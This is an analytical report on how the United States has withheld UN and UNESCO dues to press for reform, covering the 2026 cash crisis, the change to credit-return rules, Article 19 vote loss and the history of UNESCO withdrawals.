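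The offer was much vaguer than the Helms-Biden law. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that Washington promised to pay a "significant" portion of its outstanding dues in 2026 if the Secretary-General carried out the reforms. Other members could not tell how much money each reform would bring. The Secretary-General also could not carry out all the reforms himself. His spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, said that reform involved decisions that member states had to make.

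Jeff Bartos, the US representative for UN management and reform, has since claimed that the Trump administration achieved $1.1 billion in budget cuts, the elimination of more than 4,000 civilian posts and changes to how the UN reimburses countries that supply troops. He made the claim in an interview in October 2026. i24NEWS's *Trump has achieved 'impossible' UN reforms, but 'moral rot' remains* (2026) does not match these results to the April conditions. China has openly resisted the condition that concerns its own money. Its UN mission said that attempts to block China's cooperation with the UN are "doomed to fail", according to The Standard's *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues*.

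| Demand | Progress on record |
|---|---|
| Overhaul the UN pension system | The Assembly began a process to modernize the pension fund in December 2025, before the notes; the Congressional Research Service still listed this as a US goal in September 2026 |
| End long-distance business-class travel for some senior and all mid-level staff | The 2026 budget had already cut travel spending, a broader measure that does not amount to a ban |
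| Cut the UN's senior ranks further | i24NEWS gives Bartos's total for civilian posts but no breakdown by rank |
| Reduce "long-standing, ineffective peacekeeping missions" by 10% | The UN ordered a 25% cut in peacekeeping personnel in October 2025 because it lacked money |
| Stop China from paying tens of millions of dollars a year into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office | China rejected the demand |

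This evidence does not confirm that the UN has fully met any of the five demands. The changes to pensions, travel and peacekeeping came before the notes, so they cannot be responses to the notes, although months of American non-payment may have influenced the changes. The US paid $725 million in September 2026, but GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* reports that the money served to preserve the US vote in the General Assembly, so the payment does not show that Washington was satisfied.

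Congress set a condition of its own in the spending act for 2026, which required written agreements giving American auditors timely access to the financial data of each international organization that receives US money. In June 2026 the State Department reported that no UN entity had signed such an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Does withholding win reform?

Like Schaefer, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, wants to use American money as leverage. In *Reforming the UN* (2026), his testimony to the Senate in April, he said that when he presses UN officials to use American money more efficiently, he tells them that the Senate is watching. Three months later, in *UN Reform* (2026), he told a House committee that the administration had made progress in returning the organization to its core work on peace and security.

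The 2026 budget is the strongest recent evidence that withholding dues can win concessions. The General Assembly cut spending by $270 million and abolished 2,900 posts, which Yeo calls the largest reduction in the regular budget ever, both in dollars and as a percentage. At the request of the United States, the Assembly also told the UN's internal investigators to prioritize cases that might lead to disciplinary action or recover significant sums. The other members joined the United States in adopting these changes even though it had paid nothing towards its regular-budget dues during 2025.

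Estimates of the reduction differ. The $270 million cut to the regular budget is about 7% of the previous year's budget, and GZERO Media also gives 7%. The Congressional Research Service gives 15%, apparently measured from a different starting point. Bartos's $1.1 billion is about four times the regular-budget cut, so it must include savings elsewhere.

Withholding could have led to these cuts because other members accepted reforms in the hope that Washington would resume payment, as they did in 2000, or simply because the UN had less money to spend. Unpaid US dues made up 95% of the regular-budget arrears, and the Secretary-General warned of financial collapse in early 2026. Cuts forced by a lack of money would probably satisfy a government that mainly wants a smaller UN. NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* reports that US officials have spoken openly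 of putting the organization on a "starvation diet".

But the same shortage damaged work that the United States supported. The United States had brokered a peace agreement between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, and in December 2025 it voted to extend the UN peacekeeping mission in Congo. Yeo told Congress that the mission had shrunk from nearly 10,500 troops at the start of 2025 to just over 8,100 in April 2026. The Secretary-General estimated that it needed another 1,500 to 2,500 to monitor the ceasefire fully, about as many as it had lost. A country that withholds dues selectively can formally exempt a programme it favours, but a general shortage of cash affects that programme too.

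The direct financial gain to the United States was also small. Its share of a $270 million saving is about $59 million a year. The other members save the remaining $211 million, which gave them their own reason to support a smaller budget. In 2000, by contrast, other members had to pay every dollar that the United States saved through the lower ceiling.

Yeo argues that the United States gets more reform when it pays. Between 2010 and 2015, when it was mostly current on its peacekeeping dues, the UN reorganized the way it supplied its field missions. The cost per peacekeeper fell by 18%, and support and security staff fell by 3,000. In 2016 the Security Council expanded the Secretary-General's power to send home military units involved in widespread sexual abuse. These examples show that the United States does not need to withhold dues to achieve reform. But most members benefit from cheaper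 and better-disciplined missions, so the examples do not show that payment caused the reforms, or that it would have persuaded other members to take on more of the American bill.

Yeo's evidence on the peacekeeping rate is weaker. He credits American diplomats with negotiating the rate down from 28.4% in 2015 to 26.1% under the scale adopted in December 2024. For most of that period the United States was enforcing its 25% cap and building up arrears, so the reduction is not evidence that paying in full works. It is not evidence for withholding either, because China's growth would have lowered the American rate in any case.

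The five permanent members share the cost of poorer countries' peacekeeping discounts in proportion to their regular dues. As a hypothetical example, suppose the discounts total 10% of the peacekeeping budget and the five members' regular shares total 40%, including 22% for the United States. The United States then covers 22/40 of the discounts, which adds 5.5 percentage points to its 22% share and makes its peacekeeping rate 27.5%. If China's growth raises the five members' combined share to 50% and the U.S. share stays at 22%, the United States covers only 4.4 points and its rate falls to 26.4%. China's actual share of the regular budget has risen from 1.55% to 20% since the 2000 deal.

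Yeo adds that the UN assessed the United States nearly $1 billion less for peacekeeping in 2025 than a decade earlier. Most of this saving came from the fall in the total budget from $8.3 billion to $5.38 billion, which would have saved the United States about $829 million at its old rate of 28.4%. The lower rate saved roughly another $121 million.

Yeo also warns that American disengagement helps China. Between 2017 and 2021, when the United States delayed payments and left several UN bodies, candidates backed by China won the leadership of four of the fifteen specialized agencies. After the United States re-engaged, an American beat a candidate backed by Russia for the top post at the International Telecommunication Union in 2022, by 139 votes to 25. The pattern fits Yeo's argument, but China's dues and influence were also growing with its economy, and the 2022 vote took place months after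 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The clearest sign of lost goodwill comes from Haiti, where the United States needed other countries to supply troops. In September 2025 the Security Council adopted an American plan for a force of 5,500 to fight the gangs there. An earlier mission, led by Kenya and reliant on voluntary contributions, had struggled partly because the United States did not deliver money it had promised. The new plan paid for equipment and logistics through the peacekeeping budget, which should have made the funding more reliable. But during the debate China questioned whether the force was viable and cited the United States' failure to meet its funding commitments in full. More than a dozen countries have nevertheless pledged troops.

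Other members also disagree with Washington about what reform should mean. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that the budget cuts fell disproportionately on human rights work. China and a group of developing countries want reform to prioritize development, and insist that it is about more than cutting budgets and staff. Washington may therefore regard a smaller budget as a successful reform even when other governments object to losing the programmes it removed.

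The US government has not measured its results well. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the bureau responsible for UN policy had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for management reform. The bureau accepted the criticism and has begun setting up a system to track reforms.

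## What unpaid dues do to an organization's cash and the debtor's vote

When a large contributor does not pay, the UN still has to pay its staff, landlords and contractors. The severity of the shortage depends on the UN's reserves and, until June 2026, also depended on a refund rule that made the shortage worse each year. The debtor risks losing its vote in the General Assembly, but only after its debt has grown very large.

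### From a missed payment to unpaid bills

An approved budget sets what UN officials must deliver, but they can spend only what members have actually paid. The UN covers shortages from its own reserves rather than with bank loans. In October 2025, Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, said in a briefing that the UN had already borrowed all of the Working Capital Fund and expected to start on a second reserve, the Special Account, that month (United Nations, 2025). After that, it would have only the spare cash of closed international criminal tribunals.

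These reserves are small compared with the American debt. The Special Account held $238 million at the end of September 2025, according to United Nations briefing slides, while the United States owed about $1.5 billion for the regular budget alone.

When reserves run low, officials freeze hiring and cut spending on travel and consultants. If that is not enough, they delay or cancel budgeted activities. Chen recalls that the UN suspended some staff benefits in the 1980s and more recently turned off the heating at its New York headquarters in midwinter. Officials choose these cuts because they can make them quickly, so the cuts may fall on work that members value highly.

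In peacekeeping, the countries that supply troops have often borne the shortage. The UN reimburses these governments for the personnel and equipment they send, and for years it coped with a lack of cash mainly by reimbursing them late. As a result, missions were disrupted less than regular-budget work, but these governments were in effect lending the UN money to cover other members' debts.

The General Assembly eased this problem in 2019 by letting missions share their cash, and in 2022 by letting them borrow from a peacekeeping reserve. Sharing only helps while some missions have money to spare. The mission in Mali, which had an annual budget of $867 million, used to lend to others but has closed. By 2026 these arrangements were no longer enough, and the UN was cutting peacekeeping spending by 15%, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on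 Time* (2026).

### Refunds of money the UN never received

When the UN spends less than its approved budget, it must credit the difference toward members' future dues. Until June 2026, it had to give these credits even when it underspent only because members had not paid.

Suppose the UN's budget is 100 every year, one member owes 22 and never pays, and the others owe 78 and always pay. In the first year the UN receives and spends 78. The remaining 22 counts as unspent, although the UN never had it. The paying members are entitled to 78% of that sum, about 17, so the following year they pay only 61. The shortage grows every year, as the table shows.

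| Year | Paying members' dues | Their credit from the year before | Cash the UN receives | "Unspent" budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| 2 | 78 | 17.2 | 60.8 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 78 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

The example exaggerates the speed of the decline, because real debtors usually pay something and credits can take longer to arrive. It also leaves out the credit that the debtor itself received under the old rule despite not having paid.

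The old rule had a rationale. In the first year, the paying members covered all 78 of the UN's spending, although their share was only about 61. The credit compensated them for the other 17, but the UN had already spent that money.

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, in resolution 80/270. Camelli (2026), in *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works*, explains that the UN still calculates credits in the same way but now returns automatically only these amounts:

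- money set aside in earlier periods for commitments that it later cancelled
- income above what the budget expected
- unspent money from the year's dues that members have actually paid

If a member is in arrears, its share of this money reduces its debt. The UN postpones the rest of the credit until the missing dues arrive. In the example, the UN would give back nothing and receive 78 every year. The paying members would keep their claim to the 17, so they would in effect be lending it to the UN until the debtor paid.

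The change applies to the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals, starting with the peacekeeping bills of July 2026. PassBlue's *We've Prevented a Crash, Says UN Controller About the Organization's Cash Woes* (2026) reports that Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, expected the change to save about $1.2 billion in cash over twelve months. In the session that begins in 2028, the Assembly will decide whether to keep the new method.

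The UN General Assembly's draft *Credit-return methodology* (2026) states that only payment "on time, in full and without conditions" can solve the UN's cash problems. Two months earlier, the United States had attached nine conditions to its own payments. The Assembly's budget committee adopted the draft by consensus, according to the United Nations, so the United States did not block it.

The new rule weakens withholding as a form of pressure. Under the old rule, a member that withheld dues also caused the UN to collect less from everyone else in later years. Now the UN loses only the unpaid dues. Human Rights Watch points out that the cash crisis will continue as long as the United States and China do not pay in full and on time.

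### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN ended 2024 with $760 million in unpaid regular-budget dues, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). By the end of 2025 the figure had roughly doubled to a record $1.57 billion.

On 1 January 2026 the UN abolished about 2,900 posts. The Congressional Research Service reports that this involved just over 1,000 staff departures, so many of the posts were probably already vacant. Later that month, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to all 193 ambassadors that the organization faced "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

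The United States paid about $160 million in February, but at the end of April the UN still had only enough cash to meet its regular budget's legal obligations until mid-August. Even after the Assembly changed the refund rule, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said there was no cash beyond August. He planned to keep the annual meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments" (The Hitavada, *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’*, 2026).

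Large payments from China and the United States in September eased the immediate shortage. On 30 September the United States still owed $4.26 billion ($2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget), according to a Congressional Research Service report summarized in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). In November a Russian deputy foreign minister said American non-payment was still affecting the UN's work, and *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, again put the debt at about $4 billion.

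Reports of the size of the 2026 budget cut differ because some describe Guterres's proposal and others the budget that the Assembly adopted. Guterres proposed $3.238 billion, a cut of $577 million, or 15.1%, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN faces $1.6 billion shortfall as budget cuts deepen* (2025). The Assembly approved $3.45 billion, which was $270 million, or about 7%, below the 2025 budget, according to IISD.

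The 15% and 7% figures also start from different totals. The proposal's figures imply a starting point of about $3.815 billion, and those for the approved budget imply about $3.72 billion. Even measured from the higher total, the approved budget is only about 10% lower. The United Nations wrote that the approved budget "largely reflects" the proposed 15% reduction, which may be why the Congressional Research Service applied that figure to it. The 7% figure better describes the cut the Assembly approved.

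Budget cuts do little to close a gap caused by non-payment, because they also lower the dues of the members that pay. If the United States pays nothing, a cut of $270 million reduces the money coming in from everyone else by $211 million, so the cash position improves by only $59 million. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary, likewise argues that the cuts address only the spending side of the accounts.

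Guterres has nevertheless proposed cutting the budget again in 2027, by 1.2%. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that efficiency gains will not be enough to resolve the cash crisis.

### Late payment by China

China generally pays its regular-budget dues in full, but often late in the year. It finished paying for 2025 on 29 October. At the end of April 2026 it owed $429 million for the regular budget and $870 million for peacekeeping, in both cases more than any other member except the United States. Chinese diplomats say their country meets its obligations, and they blame the United States for the cash crisis.

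Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that China paid $641.4 million towards the regular budget in September. That figure may be its total for the year, since it had owed only about $430 million in the summer. Either way, China had nearly cleared its regular-budget debt by the end of the month. Member states then owed $1.46 billion in total, of which the United States owed $1.31 billion, or about 90%.

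China's peacekeeping debt is harder to explain by timing. India told the Assembly's budget committee in October that two members owed about 88% of the $4.1 billion in unpaid peacekeeping dues, or roughly $3.6 billion. If those members were the United States and China, subtracting the US debt leaves about $650 million owed by China.

Late payment and non-payment need different remedies. A larger reserve could cover the UN until October and be refilled when China paid, but it would eventually run out if the money never came. The new refund rule helps with non-payment but does little about lateness, because dues that arrive too late in the year for the UN to spend still count as unspent cash and go back to members.

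Chen suggests late fees, which would give members a reason to pay earlier. Congress opposed such charges in the Helms-Biden law.

### How a member loses its vote

Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the UN General Assembly if what it owes on 1 January for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the tribunals at least equals its dues for the two previous calendar years. It regains the vote as soon as it has paid enough to fall below that limit. The Assembly can also let a member vote if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control, such as a civil war.

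The rule's hardest test came in the 1960s. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and France had refused to pay for the Congo force. In its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, the International Court of Justice advised that these were UN expenses that members had to share. The US Congress then passed a law urging the UN to act on the opinion so that members would pay promptly.

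By late 1964 the Soviet debt had passed the limit, and the United States insisted that the Soviet Union lose its vote. Most governments wanted to avoid that confrontation, so the Assembly conducted its 1964–65 session almost entirely without votes, and nobody had to decide whether the Soviet Union could cast one. In August 1965 the United States gave up its demand and reserved the right to make a similar exception for itself.

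Since then the penalty has mostly affected smaller countries. GAO reported that 44 of the 185 members were over the limit in early 1999. By mid-May six had paid enough to recover their votes, eight had received temporary permission to vote, and 30 still could not vote. At the start of 2024 only ten countries were over the limit, and three of them had permission to vote.

Chen writes that other members deliberately keep their debts just below the limit of two years' dues. In 2019 the Secretary-General calculated that a limit of one year's dues would have brought in another $262 million from 48 members that year.

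### Paying just enough in 1999

The United States came close to the limit in the late 1990s mainly because the limit fell. The limit, equal to the country's dues for the previous two years, dropped from about $2.6 billion at the start of 1996 to an estimated $1.3 billion at the start of 2000, as peacekeeping missions closed or shrank. The country's debt changed much less over the same period.

In late 1998 it paid the UN about $198 million to keep its vote in 1999. It began that year owing $1.294 billion, only $26 million below the limit. In July, GAO estimated what would happen by 1 January 2000 if the State Department made the $508 million in payments it already planned:

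projected debt − limit = $1,435 million − $1,282 million = $153 million.

The department also wanted to pay $66 million for new missions in Kosovo and East Timor, which would have reduced the shortfall to $87 million. The first Helms-Biden payment, of $100 million, was enough to cover that, and the United States kept its vote while still owing the UN more than $1 billion.

### Paying just enough in 2026

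In late 2025 the United States was again approaching the limit. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), a post on his newsletter, casquebleu, Chen estimated that without further payments U.S. arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026, and that the country would have to pay perhaps $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. These figures imply a limit of about $4.3 billion. Chen thought it highly unlikely that the administration would pay that much, and expected the United States to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028.

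In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million. Of this, $725 million was for the regular budget and $125 million for peacekeeping in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some Republicans objected that the UN had not changed enough, according to The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). In September the UN received the $725 million and $102 million for peacekeeping. Together with the payment reported in Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026), the year's total came to

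$160 million + $725 million + $102 million = $987 million.

That almost exactly matches Chen's estimate. UN spokesman Farhan Haq said the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

The payments only slightly reduced the American debt to the regular budget. The United States began 2026 owing about $1.43 billion, was billed another $767 million and paid $885 million, which left about $1.31 billion. Its peacekeeping debt rose from $1.8 billion in February to $2.95 billion at the end of September. Its total debt was therefore larger than the $3.88 billion it had owed a year earlier.

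Washington paid close to the minimum needed to keep its Assembly vote in both 1999 and 2026, which suggests that it values the vote and expected the UN to enforce the rule. The threat of losing the vote gives it no reason to pay the rest of its debt. A country whose dues stay constant can pay nothing for nearly two years, then resume paying and keep its vote without ever clearing the debt. For the United States, that amounts to an interest-free loan of more than $4 billion.

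A country that reaches the limit has to pay about a full year's dues every year to keep its vote. Each January, the oldest year's dues drop out of the limit and the newest year's are added. The newest dues also add the same amount to the country's debt, so it must pay at least as much as it owed for the year that dropped out. If the United States starts 2027 just below the limit, it will have to pay roughly its 2025 dues that year to keep its vote in 2028.

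Smaller budgets make it harder in the short run for a debtor to keep its vote. If American dues fall, the minimum payment for 2027 will still depend on the larger bill from 2025. A government that wants a smaller UN and also wants to stay in debt without losing its vote therefore has to pay more than its current dues until the limit on its debt stops falling.

The United States would keep its Security Council veto even if it lost its Assembly vote, and Chen expects it to stay in the UN to use that veto. In October 2025, Iraq's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, complained that the member responsible for more than half of the arrears could afford to pay, was the only one to benefit from the ceiling on dues, and kept special privileges in the Security Council (United Nations, 2025).

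## Automatic funding bans and repeated exits: UNESCO

The United States has no veto at UNESCO, the specialized agency that promotes cooperation in education, science and culture and keeps the World Heritage List. It has withheld dues from the agency, left and returned, and it has given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

| Date | US president | What the United States did | Reason it gave |
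|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1984 | Ronald Reagan | Left | Political bias, poor management and budget growth |
| 1 October 2003 | George W. Bush | Returned | UNESCO had reformed |
| 31 October 2011 | Barack Obama | Stopped paying but stayed | US law banned payments after UNESCO admitted Palestine |
| 31 December 2018 | Donald Trump | Left | Bias against Israel, failure to reform and growing US arrears |
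| 2023 | Joe Biden | Returned | To counter Chinese influence |
| 31 December 2026 (planned) | Donald Trump | Leaves | "Divisive" causes, the UN's development goals and Palestinian membership |

### A partial success in the 1970s

In 1974 UNESCO's General Conference, where each member has one vote, passed three resolutions condemning Israel. Congress then stopped US payments until the president certified that UNESCO had returned to its educational, scientific and cultural purposes and had taken concrete steps to correct its political actions.

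According to *UNESCO Membership* (McHugh, 2003), a briefing for Congress, the United States then paid only $3.5 million for more than two years, the minimum it needed to keep its vote. In 1976 the General Conference let Israel join the European group of members, which ended its isolation in the organization, but two resolutions condemning Israel remained in force. President Gerald Ford still certified that UNESCO had met the conditions, and by 1978 Congress had provided the money to clear the debt.

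The United States won something by withholding dues in this case because Ford could accept a partial concession, and because letting Israel into a regional group cost the other members no money.

### The exit of 1984

On 28 December 1983 the Reagan administration gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO a year later, almost the shortest notice UNESCO's rules allow. According to GAO, the administration complained that UNESCO had taken up political issues outside its constitution, promoted the rights of states over those of individuals, let its budget grow without restraint and managed its staff and programmes badly. *Not the Time for the United States To Rejoin UNESCO*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that Washington also wanted the largest contributors to have more votes. Congress made the same demand of the UN in 1985.

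The dispute over UNESCO's spending was mainly about who decided it. The United States paid 25% of the regular budget. At the 1983 General Conference, it and five allies proposed a two-year budget of $360.6 million, but the Conference adopted a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. The difference would have cost the United States about $3.5 million over two years. In 1982, a planned increase had passed even though, by the State Department's count, the countries that voted against it or abstained paid 85% of the dues.

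UNESCO responded to the notice with some proposed changes. In May 1984 its Director-General, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, proposed to let an American subordinate make appointments up to a certain rank, and to set up working groups on duplicated programmes, budgeting and management. The Executive Board, a smaller body of member states that supervises the staff, recommended a budget with no growth for 1986–87.

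The US government was not satisfied. A panel appointed by the State Department found concrete steps towards reform but no substantial change. Assistant Secretary of State Newell objected that the Board had left room for 2% growth and had rejected American proposals to protect the Western minority. He also refused to delay the exit by a year. According to declassified papers released by the CIA, Newell sent M'Bow detailed suggestions for reform on 13 July, which left UNESCO less than six months to act on them.

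UNESCO had reason to doubt that any reform would have been enough, because leaving offered the United States political and financial benefits. Kroeger (1984) reported in *UNESCO Pullout*, for Newsday, that Representative James Scheuer described the decision as "throwing a pound of raw meat to the radical right", although his own investigation persuaded him that it was correct. Congress had frozen the combined US contribution to five large organizations at the previous year's level, and leaving UNESCO freed enough money to pay the other four in full.

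The administration planned to spend the $47 million it saved on similar work through 18 other agencies. But the National Academy of Sciences, which advised the government on alternatives, found no single substitute for UNESCO's scientific programmes. The United States therefore never cut itself off completely. *United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, a collection of official documents, records that it kept an observer mission in Paris. In 1990–91 it also gave UNESCO about $4 million voluntarily, mostly for science.

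Britain and Singapore left a year after the United States. In its notice, Britain acknowledged that UNESCO had made progress and listed nine areas that still needed reform. According to the Heritage Foundation, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and West Germany also threatened to leave but stayed.

### Reform after the Americans had gone

UNESCO's regular budget shrank by 14.3% a year in real terms in 1986–87, according to GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992). That compounds to a fall of about 27% over the two years. The United States alone had paid 25% of the budget, so the remaining members seem to have replaced almost none of the lost dues.

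Losing the money did not produce much reform while M'Bow remained in charge. Substantial reform began only after the General Conference elected Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist, to replace him in November 1987. Mayor let other officials hire staff and introduced performance-based appraisals. UNESCO cut the number of its activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91. The regular budget grew by an average of 0.6% a year in real terms between 1988 and 1993, compared with 2.5% between 1977 and 1983.

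The exits probably helped bring about the reforms, because they showed the other members that large contributors were willing to leave. But the governments that had stayed supervised those reforms. From 1987 the Executive Board examined budgets and personnel policy much more closely, and delegates from several large donors told GAO that UNESCO's governing bodies had generally resolved their concerns. These donors kept their votes and got much of what the United States had wanted, although no member got votes in proportion to its dues.

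The United States rejoined long after the reforms. In June 1993 the State Department recommended rejoining. In 1995 President Bill Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great progress on the problems that led to the US exit, but that the American budget did not allow a return. Britain went back in 1997. Koichiro Matsuura, who became Director-General in 1999, cut the staff by a quarter and abolished half of the senior posts. George W. Bush announced the American return in September 2002, in the speech in which he sought UN support over Iraq.

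The ten-year gap between the State Department's recommendation and the return weakens the case for leaving as a way to win reform. A government that leaves until an organization improves offers its return as a reward for reform, but the American return also depended on American budgets and diplomacy. Even in 2003, the two chambers of Congress disagreed about whether UNESCO had earned it. The House of Representatives voted 279 to 145 against removing the funding, while the Senate's spending committee deleted the money because it did not consider UNESCO reformed.

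The United States rejoined UNESCO with responsibility for 22% of its regular budget. Eight years later, a law passed during the country's absence cut off the money again.

### Two laws without a waiver

In April 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had declared a Palestinian state the year before, applied to join UNESCO. Congress later passed two funding bans that would apply to any UN body that accepted such an application. The 1990 law bans all US funding for the UN or any specialized agency that gives the PLO "the same standing as member states". The 1994 law bans contributions to any UN-affiliated organization that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood".

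Unlike the law that Ford applied in 1976, these laws do not provide for presidential certification and do not scale the penalty to the offence. A single vote to admit Palestine stops both dues and voluntary contributions, and only Congress can restore them.

UNESCO postponed the Palestinian application for 22 years. The American laws cannot explain all of that delay, because the United States was not a member until 2003 and paid no dues that it could withhold. In 2011 the Palestinians' bid for UN membership stalled in the Security Council, and they turned to UNESCO, where no state has a veto. A country outside the UN can join UNESCO if the Executive Board recommends it and two-thirds of the General Conference agrees. The Board voted in favour by 40 to 4 with 14 abstentions, and on 31 October the Conference approved the application by 107 to 14 with 52 abstentions. According to PBS, the United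 States cut off its funding later that day.

### Why a certain penalty failed to stop the vote

The other members had good reason to believe the threat, because the laws left Obama no choice but to carry it out. Four days before the vote, *In US, debate over laws defunding UN entities* (Mungcal, 2011) described a public argument in Washington over whether those laws were wise.

The 52 states that abstained could have blocked Palestine's admission. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the 107 votes in favour would have fallen short if 40 of these states had voted no, bringing the votes against to 54. They were unwilling to support Palestinian membership, but the prospect of UNESCO losing 22% of its regular budget did not persuade them to vote against it.

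One likely reason is that the penalty fell on UNESCO rather than on the governments that voted yes. Even if the other members had replaced all the American money, a country that paid $1 million a year would have owed only about $280,000 more. A government could therefore publicly support the Palestinians at little cost. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the membership as a whole may have lost a lot, but no single member lost much.

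The lack of a waiver did more damage to American influence after the vote. Under the laws, UNESCO could recover the money only by undoing Palestine's membership, which would have required many governments to reverse a decision they had just taken in public. Better management or fewer resolutions about Israel could not have released any money, so the cut gave members no reason to offer such smaller concessions.

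President Obama also opposed the ban. He asked Congress for power to waive it and included nearly $80 million for UNESCO in each of his next two budget requests, so other members could hope that American payments would resume even if they changed nothing. Susan Rice, then the US ambassador to the UN, told a House subcommittee in March 2012 that Congress had meant the laws as a deterrent, and that they no longer served this purpose once UNESCO had admitted Palestine. She wanted the United States to keep paying and work from inside UNESCO to persuade the other members to reverse the decision.

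Opponents of a waiver argued that if Congress restored the money, the Palestinians would have a "green light" to apply to other UN agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014) sets out both positions. They are compatible, since the ban could fail to change UNESCO and still deter other organizations from admitting the Palestinians.

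The evidence for that wider deterrent effect is limited. In November 2012, a year after the cut-off, the General Assembly voted 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions, to make Palestine a non-member observer state. That status gives no vote in the Assembly and is short of the full membership that triggers the funding ban. Some experts credit the laws with helping to keep Palestine out of the UN, but the laws may have made no difference, because a new member needs the Security Council's recommendation, which the United States can veto.

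Deterrence is more plausible at the other specialized agencies, where Washington has no veto. Their members had seen that the penalty was automatic and that Congress refused to lift it. But they could also see that the penalty had a limited effect on UNESCO, which carried on without the money.

### How UNESCO filled the gap

The cut-off left UNESCO $72 million short by the end of 2011. UNESCO reduced its 2012–13 budget by 29%, from $653 million to $465 million. The reduction was larger than the 22% that the United States had been due to pay, perhaps because UNESCO also had to cover the 2011 shortfall.

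The Director-General, Irina Bokova, cut staff travel by 73% and spending on consultants by 70%. UNESCO abolished more than 40 posts, and another 311 of its 1,854 regular-budget posts were vacant at the end of 2012. Bokova also set up an emergency fund for gifts from governments, institutions and individuals. By late 2013 it had received $75.1 million, about a third of the roughly $235 million in dues that the United States had failed to pay for 2011 to 2013. Gifts replaced a larger share of the lost dues than in the 1980s, but cuts still covered most of the shortfall.

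Bokova told the Executive Board in September 2013 that UNESCO had "balanced the books", but warned that it could not carry out its broad mission on so little money and that emergency appeals were not a long-term solution. Critics in the United States complained that UNESCO had looked for new donors instead of reforming. From UNESCO's point of view, new donors were the better answer to this threat, because no reform could have brought the American money back.

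In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference. UNESCO's rule resembles Article 19 of the UN Charter and removes the vote of a member that owes more than its dues for the current year and the year before. American diplomats could no longer vote on UNESCO's budget or its next Director-General. The United States kept its seat and vote on the Executive Board. The State Department also kept its office in Paris and "sought to weigh in on policy behind the scenes", according to MPR News' *U.S. to pull out of UNESCO amid Palestinian tensions* (2017).

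### An exit that took no money away

The Trump administration gave notice in October 2017 that the United States would leave UNESCO, a few months after the organization had listed the Old City of Hebron, in the West Bank, as an endangered Palestinian heritage site. The exit took effect at the end of 2018. TRT Español's *Con denuncias de “sesgo antiisraelí”, EE.UU. abandona la Unesco por tercera vez* (2025) treats the listing as the cause. In its own explanation, the administration also mentioned the growing arrears.

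The arrears gave the United States a practical reason to leave, since leaving stopped the debt from growing. It had paid no dues since 2011, but UNESCO still billed it every year. The debt eventually reached about $619 million, roughly eight years of dues at $77 million a year.

The 2018 exit put almost no financial pressure on UNESCO for the same reason. When the United States left in 1984, UNESCO lost a quarter of its regular budget, but by 2018 it had no American money left to lose. A government that has withheld all its dues for years can no longer apply financial pressure by threatening to leave.

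The Biden administration reversed the exit in 2023. It argued that American absence had helped China gain influence in UNESCO, and agreed to pay the $619 million the United States owed, according to Euronews' *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025). The two funding bans would have made membership pointless, but in December 2022 Congress had allowed the president to waive them for UNESCO. Palestine was still a member when the United States returned, so neither the exit nor the funding bans had achieved the exclusion that US law demanded after twelve years.

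In 2022 Congress allowed the waiver of the UNESCO funding ban that it had refused Obama, because rivalry with China had changed its view of how much the United States lost by staying out of the organization. UNESCO had made no new concession on Palestine.

### The notice of July 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a 90-day review of US membership the following month. According to Axios' *What to know about UNESCO*, the review was to examine whether UNESCO served American interests and whether it was hostile to Jews or Israel. On 22 July the administration gave notice that it would leave on 31 December 2026. The State Department objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its support for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and its admission of Palestine.

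The 2025 statement named no reforms that would persuade the United States to stay. In 1984, UNESCO could answer a letter of suggestions and try to impress a monitoring panel. But UN members had jointly adopted the goals Washington objected to in 2025, and UNESCO could not abandon them to please one member.

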